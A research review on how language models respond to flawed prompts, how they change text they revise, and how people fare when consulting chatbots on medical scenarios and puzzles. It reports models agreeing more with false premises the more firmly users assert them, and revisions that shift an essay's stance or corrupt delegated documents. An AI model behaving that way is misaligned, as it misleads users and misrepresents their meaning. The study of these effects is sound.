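Models usually understand misspelled prompts but answer them less accurately. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. Some alterations added typos, dropped small words, or split words in two. The most damaging of these word-level errors lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.5 points on average, and that of GPT-5, set to reason as little as possible, by 9.3. The most damaging paraphrase lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points. These figures overstate the typical loss, because they cover only the worst alteration of each kind and come from single runs. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 2 points on one of the tests. Reasoning step by step before answering made the model more accurate but hardly more robust, reducing the average loss from word-level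 errors only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied the prose that models return to people writing in a second language, which multiple-choice tests don't measure. They took real Chinese-language requests for writing help and had a model translate each into English at several levels of proficiency. One of the weaker versions begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". Proficiency ranged from 1 to 4 on five dimensions: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). Thirty-four models with downloadable weights then answered 5,000 of these prompts.

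The models mostly did not copy surface errors, and answered a request full of misspellings with correct spelling. In a separate analysis of three fairly small models, however, prompts with richer content, better organisation and a wider vocabulary got answers that another model rated higher on the same kinds of quality. Better grammar and spelling in the prompt went with slightly lower ratings. The link between richer prompts and higher-rated answers fits the hypothesis that models adjust their writing to how competent the user seems, and usage records suggest that prompts and answers also match in education level.

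Better prompts also got better answers overall. Scoring one level higher on a single dimension of the prompt was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality on a five-point scale, with the largest rises for content and mechanics. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of about 0.21 points. The paper discusses these results under the heading of correctness, but the score is a judging model's overall rating of the answer, which correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.55). These results therefore do not show that less fluent users get more factual errors.

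These coefficients allow a rough estimate of gain. They cover four dimensions, because Zhou and colleagues left out organisation, which overlapped too much with the others. The coefficients range from 0.04 to 0.14, so their sum must be between 0.26 and 0.46. If the effects are additive, raising a prompt from the lowest level to the highest on all four dimensions improves the answer by about 0.8 to 1.4 points, or 20% to 35% of the output scale. Since this change spans the whole input scale, the slope is 0.2 to 0.35. The two scales are not really comparable, and a prompt with poor content may be missing information as well as being badly written, but the slope is clearly positive and well below 1.

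It is also doubtful that the effects of separate improvements to a prompt add up. *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?* (Do, Dinh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 150 papers and guides and found 21 recommended properties of prompts, from politeness to worked examples. In the paper's tests on reasoning tasks, improving one property often helped more than improving several at once, and which one helped most depended on the model and the task.

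Better wording might also make the quality of answers more consistent. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 12,000 instructions ten times each. Two versions rephrased the instruction, two surrounded it with irrelevant background, two changed its style, two made it vaguer and two added typos and other mistakes. One model answered all 132,000 prompts, including the originals, and another scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with high average scores also had the smallest spread in scores between versions, a pattern Xie and colleagues call a scaling law. Part of this pattern may come from the 100-point limit, since scores already in the 90s have little room to vary.

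Technical terms, such as "algorithm" and "specification", and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast", were especially common in the instructions with high and consistent scores. Xie and colleagues then built a tool that adds both kinds of words to a prompt, and tried it on 2,000 samples in each of six types of task. The standard deviation of the scores fell by 23% in mathematics, 40% in programming and 53% in creative writing. Average scores rose from 77 to 83 in programming, and also rose in mathematics, logic puzzles and format conversion. They fell from 79 to 73 in creative writing and from 83 to 81 in health.

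However, the tool can also add requirements the user did not choose. In one example, it turns a request to sort a list into a request for QuickSort, a particular sorting method. Answers naturally vary less when the prompt is more specific. The added requirements may also be why creative writing got worse. Some of the spread is also due to chance, since each version got only one answer.

### Completeness

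A longer prompt helps most when the additions are things the user wants. Ghosh (2026), in *Less Back-and-Forth*, compared three ways of giving ChatGPT, Claude and Grok eight short tasks. The first was a bare request, such as "Plan a vacation in Europe". The second filled in a checklist of rules, context and format, so that the vacation became a seven-day trip for two adults interested in art, with a budget of about $2,500, vegetarian food and no driving. The third was the bare request plus an instruction to ask clarifying questions first. Each answer could get up to 8 marks for completion, correctness, compliance with the request and clarity.

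Bare requests averaged 5.67, requests with clarifying questions 6.67, and checklist requests 7.50. The checklist helped most in programming, where it raised the average from 4.67 to 7.83, and least in explanation, from 6.50 to 7.33. For Claude, clarifying questions worked about as well as the checklist (7.38 against 7.25), but for Grok they were barely better than the bare request (5.50 against 5.38). Grok's questions were often relevant, but its final answers sometimes strayed from the task, so it seems to have made poor use of the replies.

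This is weak evidence about the size of the effect. There were only 72 trials, and the scorers were not blind to the type of prompt. In programming, the bare request was "Generate code for user input", while the checklist version specified a Python program that tests whether a string is a palindrome. The second is a different and easy task, so the 3-point difference between them is a poor measure of how much a user gains by adding detail to a request that already makes sense.

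The direction of the effect follows from the data-processing inequality, but how much a missing detail matters depends on the task. A poor guess about a holiday budget is easy to correct in the next message, while a poor guess about a symptom left out of a request for medical advice may do more harm.

### Cues about effort and skill

Some sentences in a prompt improve the answer without adding any information about the task. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese, once for each of two prompts. In one experiment, only one of the prompts ended by stressing how important it was to do well. In another, one prompt called the model "world-class" at the task and the other called it "skilled". Three judging models then chose the better text by majority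 vote without seeing the prompts. The table shows how often they preferred the version with the stronger cue, leaving out ties. If the cue had no effect, they would prefer that version 50% of the time.

| Task | Appeal for effort | "World-class" rather than "skilled" |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 84.0% | 74.4% |
| Grant abstracts | 80.6% | 60.8% |
| Incident reports | 80.7% | 55.1% |
| Translations | 61.8% | 54.4% |
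| All tasks | 76.8% | 61.2% |

For incident reports and translations, the effect of "world-class" is too small to distinguish from chance. The other results are clear, but they measure how often one text beat another, not by how much. Length explains some of the preference, because judges tended to prefer longer texts and the appeal for effort made incident reports about 66 words longer and essays about 17 words longer. A separate model that compared the essays point by point also rated the argument as deeper in those written with the appeal.

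Some cues did not work. Promising to fund an outcome that the model had ranked highly in earlier choices did no better than promising to fund one it had ranked low (a win rate of 51.2%). When the prompt said that success would fund a harmful cause, the text won only 40.5% of the time against text written with no cause attached.

The effort result means that a model's ordinary answer is often not its best. Andreas similarly found that attributing answers to a careful "Professor Smith" made older models more truthful, so some sensitivity to implied skill seems to survive post-training. But this does not make the model an amplifier of its user's thinking, because anyone who knows the trick can add a sentence about effort, and it helps a confused request as readily as a clear one.

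### Errors in the content

The early evidence on errors came from programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that OpenAI's Codex, a model trained to write code, tended to produce more bugs when the code in the prompt contained subtle ones, even though the prompt also told it to write correct code. It wrote fewer bugs after good code, so it was capable of better. We would expect a model trained to predict the next word to match the quality of its prompt in this way. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), Dinh, Zhao and colleagues swapped operators in half-finished programs to create potential bugs. A single swap cut the share of programs that a small model completed correctly by more than half.

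Later models lose less, although the tests differ. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) gave models code from elsewhere that did not fit its new surroundings. With this misleading code, the share of attempts that produced working code fell from 69% to 53% for GPT-4o and from 71% to 53% for DeepSeek-V3. In both models, mismatches in what the code did caused a loss of about a third, while mismatches in its interface, the part that connects it to other code, caused a loss of 10% to 13%. One likely reason is that the surrounding code shows what the interface should look like, whereas a function that does the wrong thing may look normal.

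Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, tested more recent models on 356 failed attempts at contest problems by human programmers. GPT-5.1 solved about 96% of the problems when it started from scratch and 89% when it had to repair the failed attempt. With its reasoning switched off, it solved 70% and 53%. Reasoning therefore reduced the drop caused by starting with faulty code from 17 points to 7, although such differences also tend to shrink when a model solves nearly every problem.

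Even the 7 points may not all come from the bugs. Stoica and colleagues told the model to change as few lines as possible and warned that it would lose points for every extra change. When they used a prompt with more elaborate rules for keeping changes small, the success rate fell further, to 84%. The model may also have seen some of the problems in training, which would help it most when starting from scratch. When the attempt matched the programmer's own correction by 90% or more, GPT-5.1 did as well with it (95%) as without it (93%). In the group furthest from the correction, the model succeeded 83% of the time when repairing the attempt and 97% when starting from scratch. The results for these two groups fit the idea of the model as an error corrector, though the groups in between do not follow a smooth trend.

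The GPT-5.1 prompt stated that the code had a bug, whereas Codex had to detect the bugs without being told. Users can point out mistakes they know about, but they have not noticed most of the mistakes in their prompts.

False premises are the clearest case of this. A user who asks why vitamin C cures colds, rather than whether it does, has already assumed something false and is asking the model to build on it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reports that even models trained for the purpose have difficulty reliably identifying and refuting such premises. It cites a 2024 study of health questions in which models agreed more often with a claim, even a false one, when the question presupposed it more strongly. So a model may be less likely to correct a false belief the more firmly the user holds it. Training models to challenge premises more often also carries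 a risk, because weak premise-checking makes models worse at answering ordinary questions, according to *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026).

These tests can show that an error in the prompt carries over into the answer, but they rarely show whether the model adds to it. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reproduces scoring instructions that give an answer 1 if it challenges the false premise and 0 if it treats the premise as true. An answer that only repeats the premise therefore gets the same score as one that adds more false claims. Telling them apart would require a score for how much false material the answer contains.

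### What models repair and what they pass on

Current models repair a fault in a prompt when they can infer what was intended from the rest of the prompt or from general knowledge. They can do this for many bugs in nearly correct code and for most misspellings and clumsy sentences, though misspellings and clumsy sentences still cause a few extra wrong answers. When the model can't infer what was intended, as with an unstated budget or an unannounced change in the code's purpose, it has to guess, and the user may not notice that it has. False premises don't fit neatly into either case, because the model often has the knowledge to correct them but does not always use it.

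On this evidence, a language model working alone is closer to an imperfect error corrector than to an amplifier. Better prompts get better answers, but the slope can be estimated only in the study of second-language writing, where it is about a third or less. With a slope that low, the answers differ less than the prompts do.

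## What a model changes when it rewrites human text

Most prompts in the tests so far were questions or tasks, but people also ask models to improve text they have written. An ideal amplifier would express the same meaning more strongly. Abdulhai, White and colleagues, in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), examined how much of the meaning survives, using an essay-writing experiment, model revisions of older essays, and peer reviews from an AI conference.

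### The essay experiment

Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 had access to a chatbot, but many ignored it or asked it only for information or advice. The researchers used chat transcripts, finished essays and participants' own estimates to separate them from the extensive users. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

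The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among extensive users than among people without a chatbot. The increase is relative, so if 30 in every 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 51 in every 100 by extensive users would be. Extensive users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as unaided writers were with theirs.

Access to the chatbot was assigned at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it, and people with no firm opinion about money may be more willing to let a chatbot write their essay. The questionnaire before the task covered writing habits and attitudes to AI, not views on money, so nobody knows how many of the neutral essays misrepresented their authors. There were also few extensive users, about 26 judging by the reported test statistics. The light users' essays resembled the unaided ones,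 but the light-use group included people who had not used the chatbot at all.

### Revising essays from 2021

The second part avoids self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars from a collection made in 2021, before chatbots were common. The collection includes each author's first draft, an expert's comments on it and the author's revision. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same first drafts under five instructions, with and without the expert's comments.

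To measure changes in meaning, the researchers used embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They reduced each list to the two dimensions along which the essays varied most, which turns every revision into an arrow on a flat map. The authors' own revisions gave short arrows pointing in many directions. The models' arrows were longer and mostly pointed the same way. Word counts show a similar contrast for general revisions:

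| Change from the first draft | Authors' own revisions | Models' revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% | Down 40–60% |
| Adjectives | Typically under 5% | Up 57–90% |
| Positive words | Typically under 5% | Up 37–54% |
| Negative words | Typically under 5% | Up 24–38% |

The models also changed some essays' conclusions. Abdulhai and colleagues give examples in which a revision plays down the drawbacks of self-driving cars and moves the essay towards supporting the technology.

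The meaning shifted even when the models were asked only to revise the grammar, but much less. On one of the maps, the average shift without expert comments was 0.04 for Gemini and 0.05 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.35 and 0.24 for what the researchers call minimal edits. That label is misleading, because the instruction for those edits was to rewrite the essay at a similar length. On another map, adding the expert's comments to the grammar instruction roughly tripled the shift for both models. Those comments describe how the essay should change, so the models were no longer being asked only to revise grammar. The evidence that models change the meaning is therefore strong for open-ended revision and much weaker for grammar correction.

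### Peer reviews

The third part covers the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, which received about 75,000 reviews. A commercial detector classified 21% of them as AI-generated, although the conference forbids such reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that had one review written entirely by a person and one generated entirely by a model, then used GPT-4o to list the main strengths and weaknesses in each review.

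Human reviews mentioned clarity more often than AI-generated ones, both as a strength (about 17% versus 12%) and as a weakness (14% versus 6%). AI-generated reviews praised reproducibility more than twice as often as human reviews, but only in about 4% of cases. They also gave higher scores, with a reported average of 4.43 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.13 for human reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this difference as 10%, and in one place as a full point, but it is 0.3 points, or about 7%.

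Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers, but not between reviewers. Reviewers who have a model write their review may already be less careful or more lenient than others. The comparison also lacks a human draft of the AI-generated review, so it shows that AI-generated reviews use somewhat different criteria from human ones, but not that a model changed what a reviewer meant.

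### Why averaging does not remove the changes

Averaging many rewrites removes sampling noise but leaves any change they all share, just as averaging recordings does not restore a clipped note. A user who dislikes a rewrite and asks for another will therefore get different wording with the same slant.

The arrows on Abdulhai and colleagues' maps show that the slant is similar for different essays. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, also checked whether it persists over repeated runs. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 personal stories, and van Nuenen compared 13 features of style before and after. Each feature changed in the same direction in all three models. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Replacing "improve" with "rewrite" in the prompt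 made almost no difference. On a sample of 50 stories, the pattern of changes was nearly identical at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1, with correlations above 0.96.

Asking the model to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by 32%. The request helped most with features that models add, such as emotional words, and least with those they remove, such as first-person pronouns. The change was more than twice as large for Gemini as for GPT-5.4.

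The model seems to move texts towards a particular style rather than change every text by the same amount. For example, contractions fell sharply in transcripts of speech but hardly at all in written recollections that were already fairly formal. Changes of this kind make texts more alike, because the texts furthest from that style change the most.

### Whether different writers' texts become more alike

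In van Nuenen's study, the stories became modestly more alike after Claude rewrote them. Their average distance from the centre of the group, measured on 58 stylistic features, fell by 9%.

Most research on this question compares meaning rather than style, using the cosine similarity between embeddings. The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) calculated it for every pair of petitions posted in the same country and week, and compared the trend where an AI writing tool was available with the trend where it was not. The tool raised the average similarity by 0.056, or 23% of the starting level of 0.240.

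However, cosine similarity can also depend on text length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to 10 words and then to 150. With one common embedding model, the average similarity was 0.904 for the short versions and 0.968 for the long ones. They list the petition study among those at risk of this problem because petition length may have changed between the periods it compares. They did not reanalyse the study's data, so its result may still be right.

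Liu and Shu reanalysed an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which some people wrote short stories after seeing an idea from a model. The original analysis found that these stories were 0.56 standard deviations more similar to one another than unaided stories were. Liu and Shu found a difference of 0.29 to 0.50 with three other embedding models. The assisted stories were 10–17% longer, and in a check that controlled for length, the difference fell to 0.21, which is borderline statistically significant.

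Evidence from public websites is weaker still. On two technical question-and-answer sites, the similarity between answers appeared to jump after ChatGPT's release, but the jump was at least as large when Liu and Shu replaced every answer with a random one of about the same length. It appeared because answers had become longer. They also found no rise in similarity on two political forums after correcting for length. So there is fair evidence that people who take ideas or wording from the same model write more similar texts, but not that whole websites have converged.

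### Text passed repeatedly through a model

If each rewrite moves a text towards the form the model tends to produce, repeated rewriting should reveal that form. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through 100 successive calls to Gemini 3 Flash. Each call received only the previous output and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They repeated every chain 100 times.

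Ten of the texts made the same claims about artificial sweeteners and weight, in language that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, they started 4.81 points apart and finished 0.60 apart, all close to 4.4. The tentative texts became more assertive and the overconfident ones less so. The gain for expressed certainty over the whole chain was therefore 0.60 / 4.81, or about an eighth, whereas an amplifier would have a gain above 1.

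In another test, a news story with 26 marked details kept only 8.8 of them on average, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. This is partly because the instruction was to pass on the important parts, which means summarising. The text shrank from 195 words to about 50, so the final version held more of the marked details per word than the original. The name of the city always survived, but half of the hedges, such as a budget being "likely" to rise, disappeared after one step. A reader at the end of the chain could therefore take a prediction for a fact.

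The final versions had lost two thirds of the original story's marked details, but their cosine similarity to it was still about 0.78. Van Nuenen's study reports similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 between stories and their rewrites as evidence that the content survived. Because so much detail can be lost at 0.78, a score of 0.84 shows that the subject is the same but not that every claim is.

Models also lose content in edits that are supposed to preserve everything. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on pairs of edits that cancel out, such as splitting a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense and then merging them again. After 20 edits, the documents should have been identical to the originals, but the three best models had lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average, and the average for all 19 was about 50%.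 Most of the damage came from a few severe failures between nearly perfect rounds, so the loss looks more like occasional accidents than a steady drift. Python code was an exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost completely. Newer models probably do better, since the score for content preserved rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, tested in versions 16 months apart.

Repeated rewriting does not always settle on one wording. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), one small model at temperature zero alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, models kept producing new sentences for much longer. The style may still settle. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) reports that scientific abstracts reach a style typical of the model within a few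 rounds of revision, and that temperature affects how much they vary around that style rather than the direction in which they change.

### Whether human editors do the same

Human editors also change meaning, and a newspaper's copy desk pushes every contributor towards one house style. Models differ partly in their reach, since a house style affects one newspaper, while van Nuenen found the same tendencies in models from three companies that serve a large share of all users.

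A fair test would give the same drafts and instructions to models and to professional editors, then ask the writers which changes misrepresent them. Abdulhai and colleagues instead compare models' revisions with those made by the essays' own writers. An editor who changes an essay's conclusion overrules its writer, who would presumably change it only after changing their mind. The comparison therefore shows that models do not revise a text as its writer would, which is the standard Biddulph proposed for an amplifier, but not that they take more liberties than an editor would. Van Nuenen's study has no human revisions.

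Translation offers a more direct comparison. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) reports that human editors of draft translations changed 52.2% of the segments, while models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families changed between 87% and 99% of the segments in human drafts. The human editors were also slightly more likely to change a segment if the draft was too literal. These figures count all changed segments, including any whose meaning stayed the same, but they suggest that the models were much more likely than people to change an acceptable sentence.

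## Experiments in which people consult a model

A score for a model's answer doesn't measure how well users decide what to tell the model or what to do with its reply. Two studies from 2026 show that people can go wrong at these steps. In a medical trial, members of the public consulted models that could identify the illness, but most still didn't identify it. In a set of reasoning experiments, people accepted wrong answers to puzzles, including some they would have solved alone.

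### Ten medical scenarios

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked them to imagine having the symptoms in one or two short scenarios. Three doctors had revised ten scenarios, on conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and hay fever, until they agreed on the best course of action for each. The scenarios also contained details irrelevant to the illness, which participants had to filter out. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Their answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from a list that four other doctors had drawn up.

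The trial randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. The trial therefore compares chatbots with ordinary web research rather than with unaided judgement. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

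The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions. The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

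The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group succeeded at most 48% of the time. The control group and the chatbot users did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Overall, participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the models alone, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

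### Where the right answer was lost

On average, the three models named a relevant condition in about 95% of their answers when given the full scenario, and in 69% of their conversations with participants. Participants named one in at most 34% of their final answers. The rate in conversations was thus about 72% of the rate for the models alone, and the rate in final answers was about half the rate in conversations. More of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition than before.

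Incomplete messages explain part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of the 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour, to which the model suggested indigestion. The participant had left out where the pain was and how often it came, details that point to gallstones. A doctor would have asked about them, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

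The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model gave a correct answer first and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, a model wrote mainly about one unimportant term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One user received part of an American phone number together with the Australian emergency number.

The best-known example from the trial involves two people given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care, which was correct. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency between very similar messages. But only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of such a bleed. The difference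 in advice may therefore be due to the missing detail rather than to chance, and one answer to each message is not enough to tell which. The first answer was poor in either case, because the doctors' list for this scenario also included meningitis, which fits the three symptoms both people reported.

The second loss, between the conversation and the final answer, has more to do with how participants chose among the model's suggestions. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant, and participants named 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. Choosing at random from the suggestions would have given about 34.0%, so participants were only slightly better than chance at recognising the relevant ones.

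The drop from 95% to 34% somewhat exaggerates what users lost. An answer was correct if it included one relevant condition, so the short lists participants wrote had less chance of being correct than longer ones. Participants also had to explain a decision, and some may have left out possibilities they had read but considered unlikely. Neither point explains why the control group did better, since it answered the same questions under the same scoring rule.

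Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they struggled with different scenarios than real people did. Exam scores were also a poor guide to how real people would do. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition, while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. A developer who tests a medical chatbot only on exams or simulated patients could therefore miss most of the trouble real people have using it.

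### Whether newer systems do better

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. A member of the team writes in *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an article on the website of the vaccine alliance Gavi, that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Better medical knowledge alone could not help much, because the models already identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases. A newer model could still help by asking more questions or stating its conclusion more clearly.

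The best evidence on having a chatbot ask users questions comes from a Google study. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users who described real symptoms to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini models. One version, the basic Gemini 2.0 Flash, let users decide what to mention. The other four interviewed users before listing possible diagnoses. Two of them used standard questions from medical training, and two used questions the model chose.

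Breda and colleagues compared the chatbot's five leading diagnoses with the diagnosis participants said a clinician had given them. The list included that diagnosis 77.5% of the time with the standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the interviewing versions were 27.6% more accurate than the basic one. Doctors who read the same conversations were less accurate than the chatbot, so better information alone does not explain the advantage.

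An interview can therefore recover much of what users leave out. The study provides less evidence about the second loss, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list and not what participants took from it. They also had no group without a chatbot, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is no longer a recent model.

Medical training may help people use a model, because medical students are more likely than the public to know which findings to give it and which of its suggestions fits them. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students, in which those with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time and those without one 32.4%. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. These results are hard to compare directly with those from experiments on the public, because the trial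 used different cases and a different form of question.

Two further trials test chatbots for medical diagnosis and triage with members of the public. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people to compare a chatbot with internet search. It finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to be out yet. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, which is still recruiting, compares a standard chatbot with a structured one meant to help users report their symptoms fully and interpret the advice correctly.

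### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied the opposite failure, in which people accept a wrong answer from a model. They used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy, but people have to notice that their first answer needs checking.

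In the first of three experiments, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short, confident explanation in both cases. What participants typed therefore did not affect whether its answer was right.

Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chat. Access to the correct assistant raised the share solved by about 25 percentage points, and access to the wrong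 one lowered it by about 14, which the paper's abstract rounds to 15.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which means adopting a model's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps control of the reasoning, as when using a calculator. Across all three experiments, when participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. Participants rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but were still wrong 7.1% of the time.

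These percentages overstate how often the assistant changed someone's answer, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to give anyway. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. If the chat had no effect on puzzles where people left it closed, the whole loss of 14.3 points came from the 52.8% of puzzles where they opened it, which means accuracy fell by about 27 points on those puzzles. So of the roughly 80 in every 100 people who followed a wrong answer, about 53 would probably have been wrong without it. Scores alone also don't show whether someone copied the answer or thought about the explanation and found it convincing.

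Using the assistant raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 100, people with the assistant rated their confidence at 77.0 on average, compared with 65.3 for those without it. The assistant was right about half the time, and people who used it averaged around 51% accuracy, only 5 or 6 points higher than people working alone. People who happened to be given more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

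### How often the model has to be right

The three accuracy figures make it possible to calculate when access helps. If the model is right with probability p, then the expected accuracy of people who have access to it is

31.5% + p × (71.0% − 31.5%)

People with access to the model have the same average score as people working alone, 45.8%, when the model's probability of being right is p = 14.3 / 39.5, or about 36%. A model that is right more often than that raises the average score, which is why access helped on average in the experiment even though the assistant was wrong half the time.

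The calculation assumes that people consult and follow the model as often as they did in the experiment, whatever its error rate. They might instead abandon a model that was right only 40% of the time, or stop checking one that was right 99% of the time. If everyone consulted the model on every puzzle and always accepted its answer, their accuracy would equal the model's, and the break-even point would rise to 45.8%. The experiment's break-even point is lower partly because people rejected wrong answers more often than right ones. They may also have asked for help mainly with puzzles they would have failed.

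The calculation also assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and that the model's errors are like those in the experiment. Both assumptions may fail outside the experiment. Missing an emergency does far more harm than correctly diagnosing a cold does good, and an absurd answer is easier to reject than the tempting kind that Shaw and Nave chose.

The break-even point also depends on how well people do alone. In the third experiment, half the participants got 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The last column of this table shows the result of applying the same formula to each half.

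| Condition | Alone | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Incentive and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The figures for working alone come from one puzzle per person, so these break-even points are rough. Still, incentives and feedback raised accuracy in every column, most of all for people working alone. As a result, the loss from a wrong assistant grew from about 12 points to 19. Access to an assistant that was right half the time helped unmotivated people but made little difference to motivated people.

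### What made people resist wrong answers

Financial incentives and feedback made participants more selective. The share of wrong answers they rejected after consulting the assistant rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, though they still accepted more than half. They also accepted slightly more of the correct answers. Because the incentives and feedback were introduced together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

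In the second experiment, limiting some participants to 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy without the assistant from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under this limit, people who opened the chat at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the assistant was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. The limit did not clearly make them more likely to follow the assistant. They accepted 72.3% of its wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without it. The main change was that people who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to have time to find the right one.

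Shaw and Nave also measured three traits. Across all the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed effortful thinking were less likely to. Only the result for trust was consistent, since neither of the other traits predicted whether people followed wrong answers in the second experiment. Participants answered the questions about trust after the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the assistant and felt it had gone well.

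### Willingness to say "I don't know"

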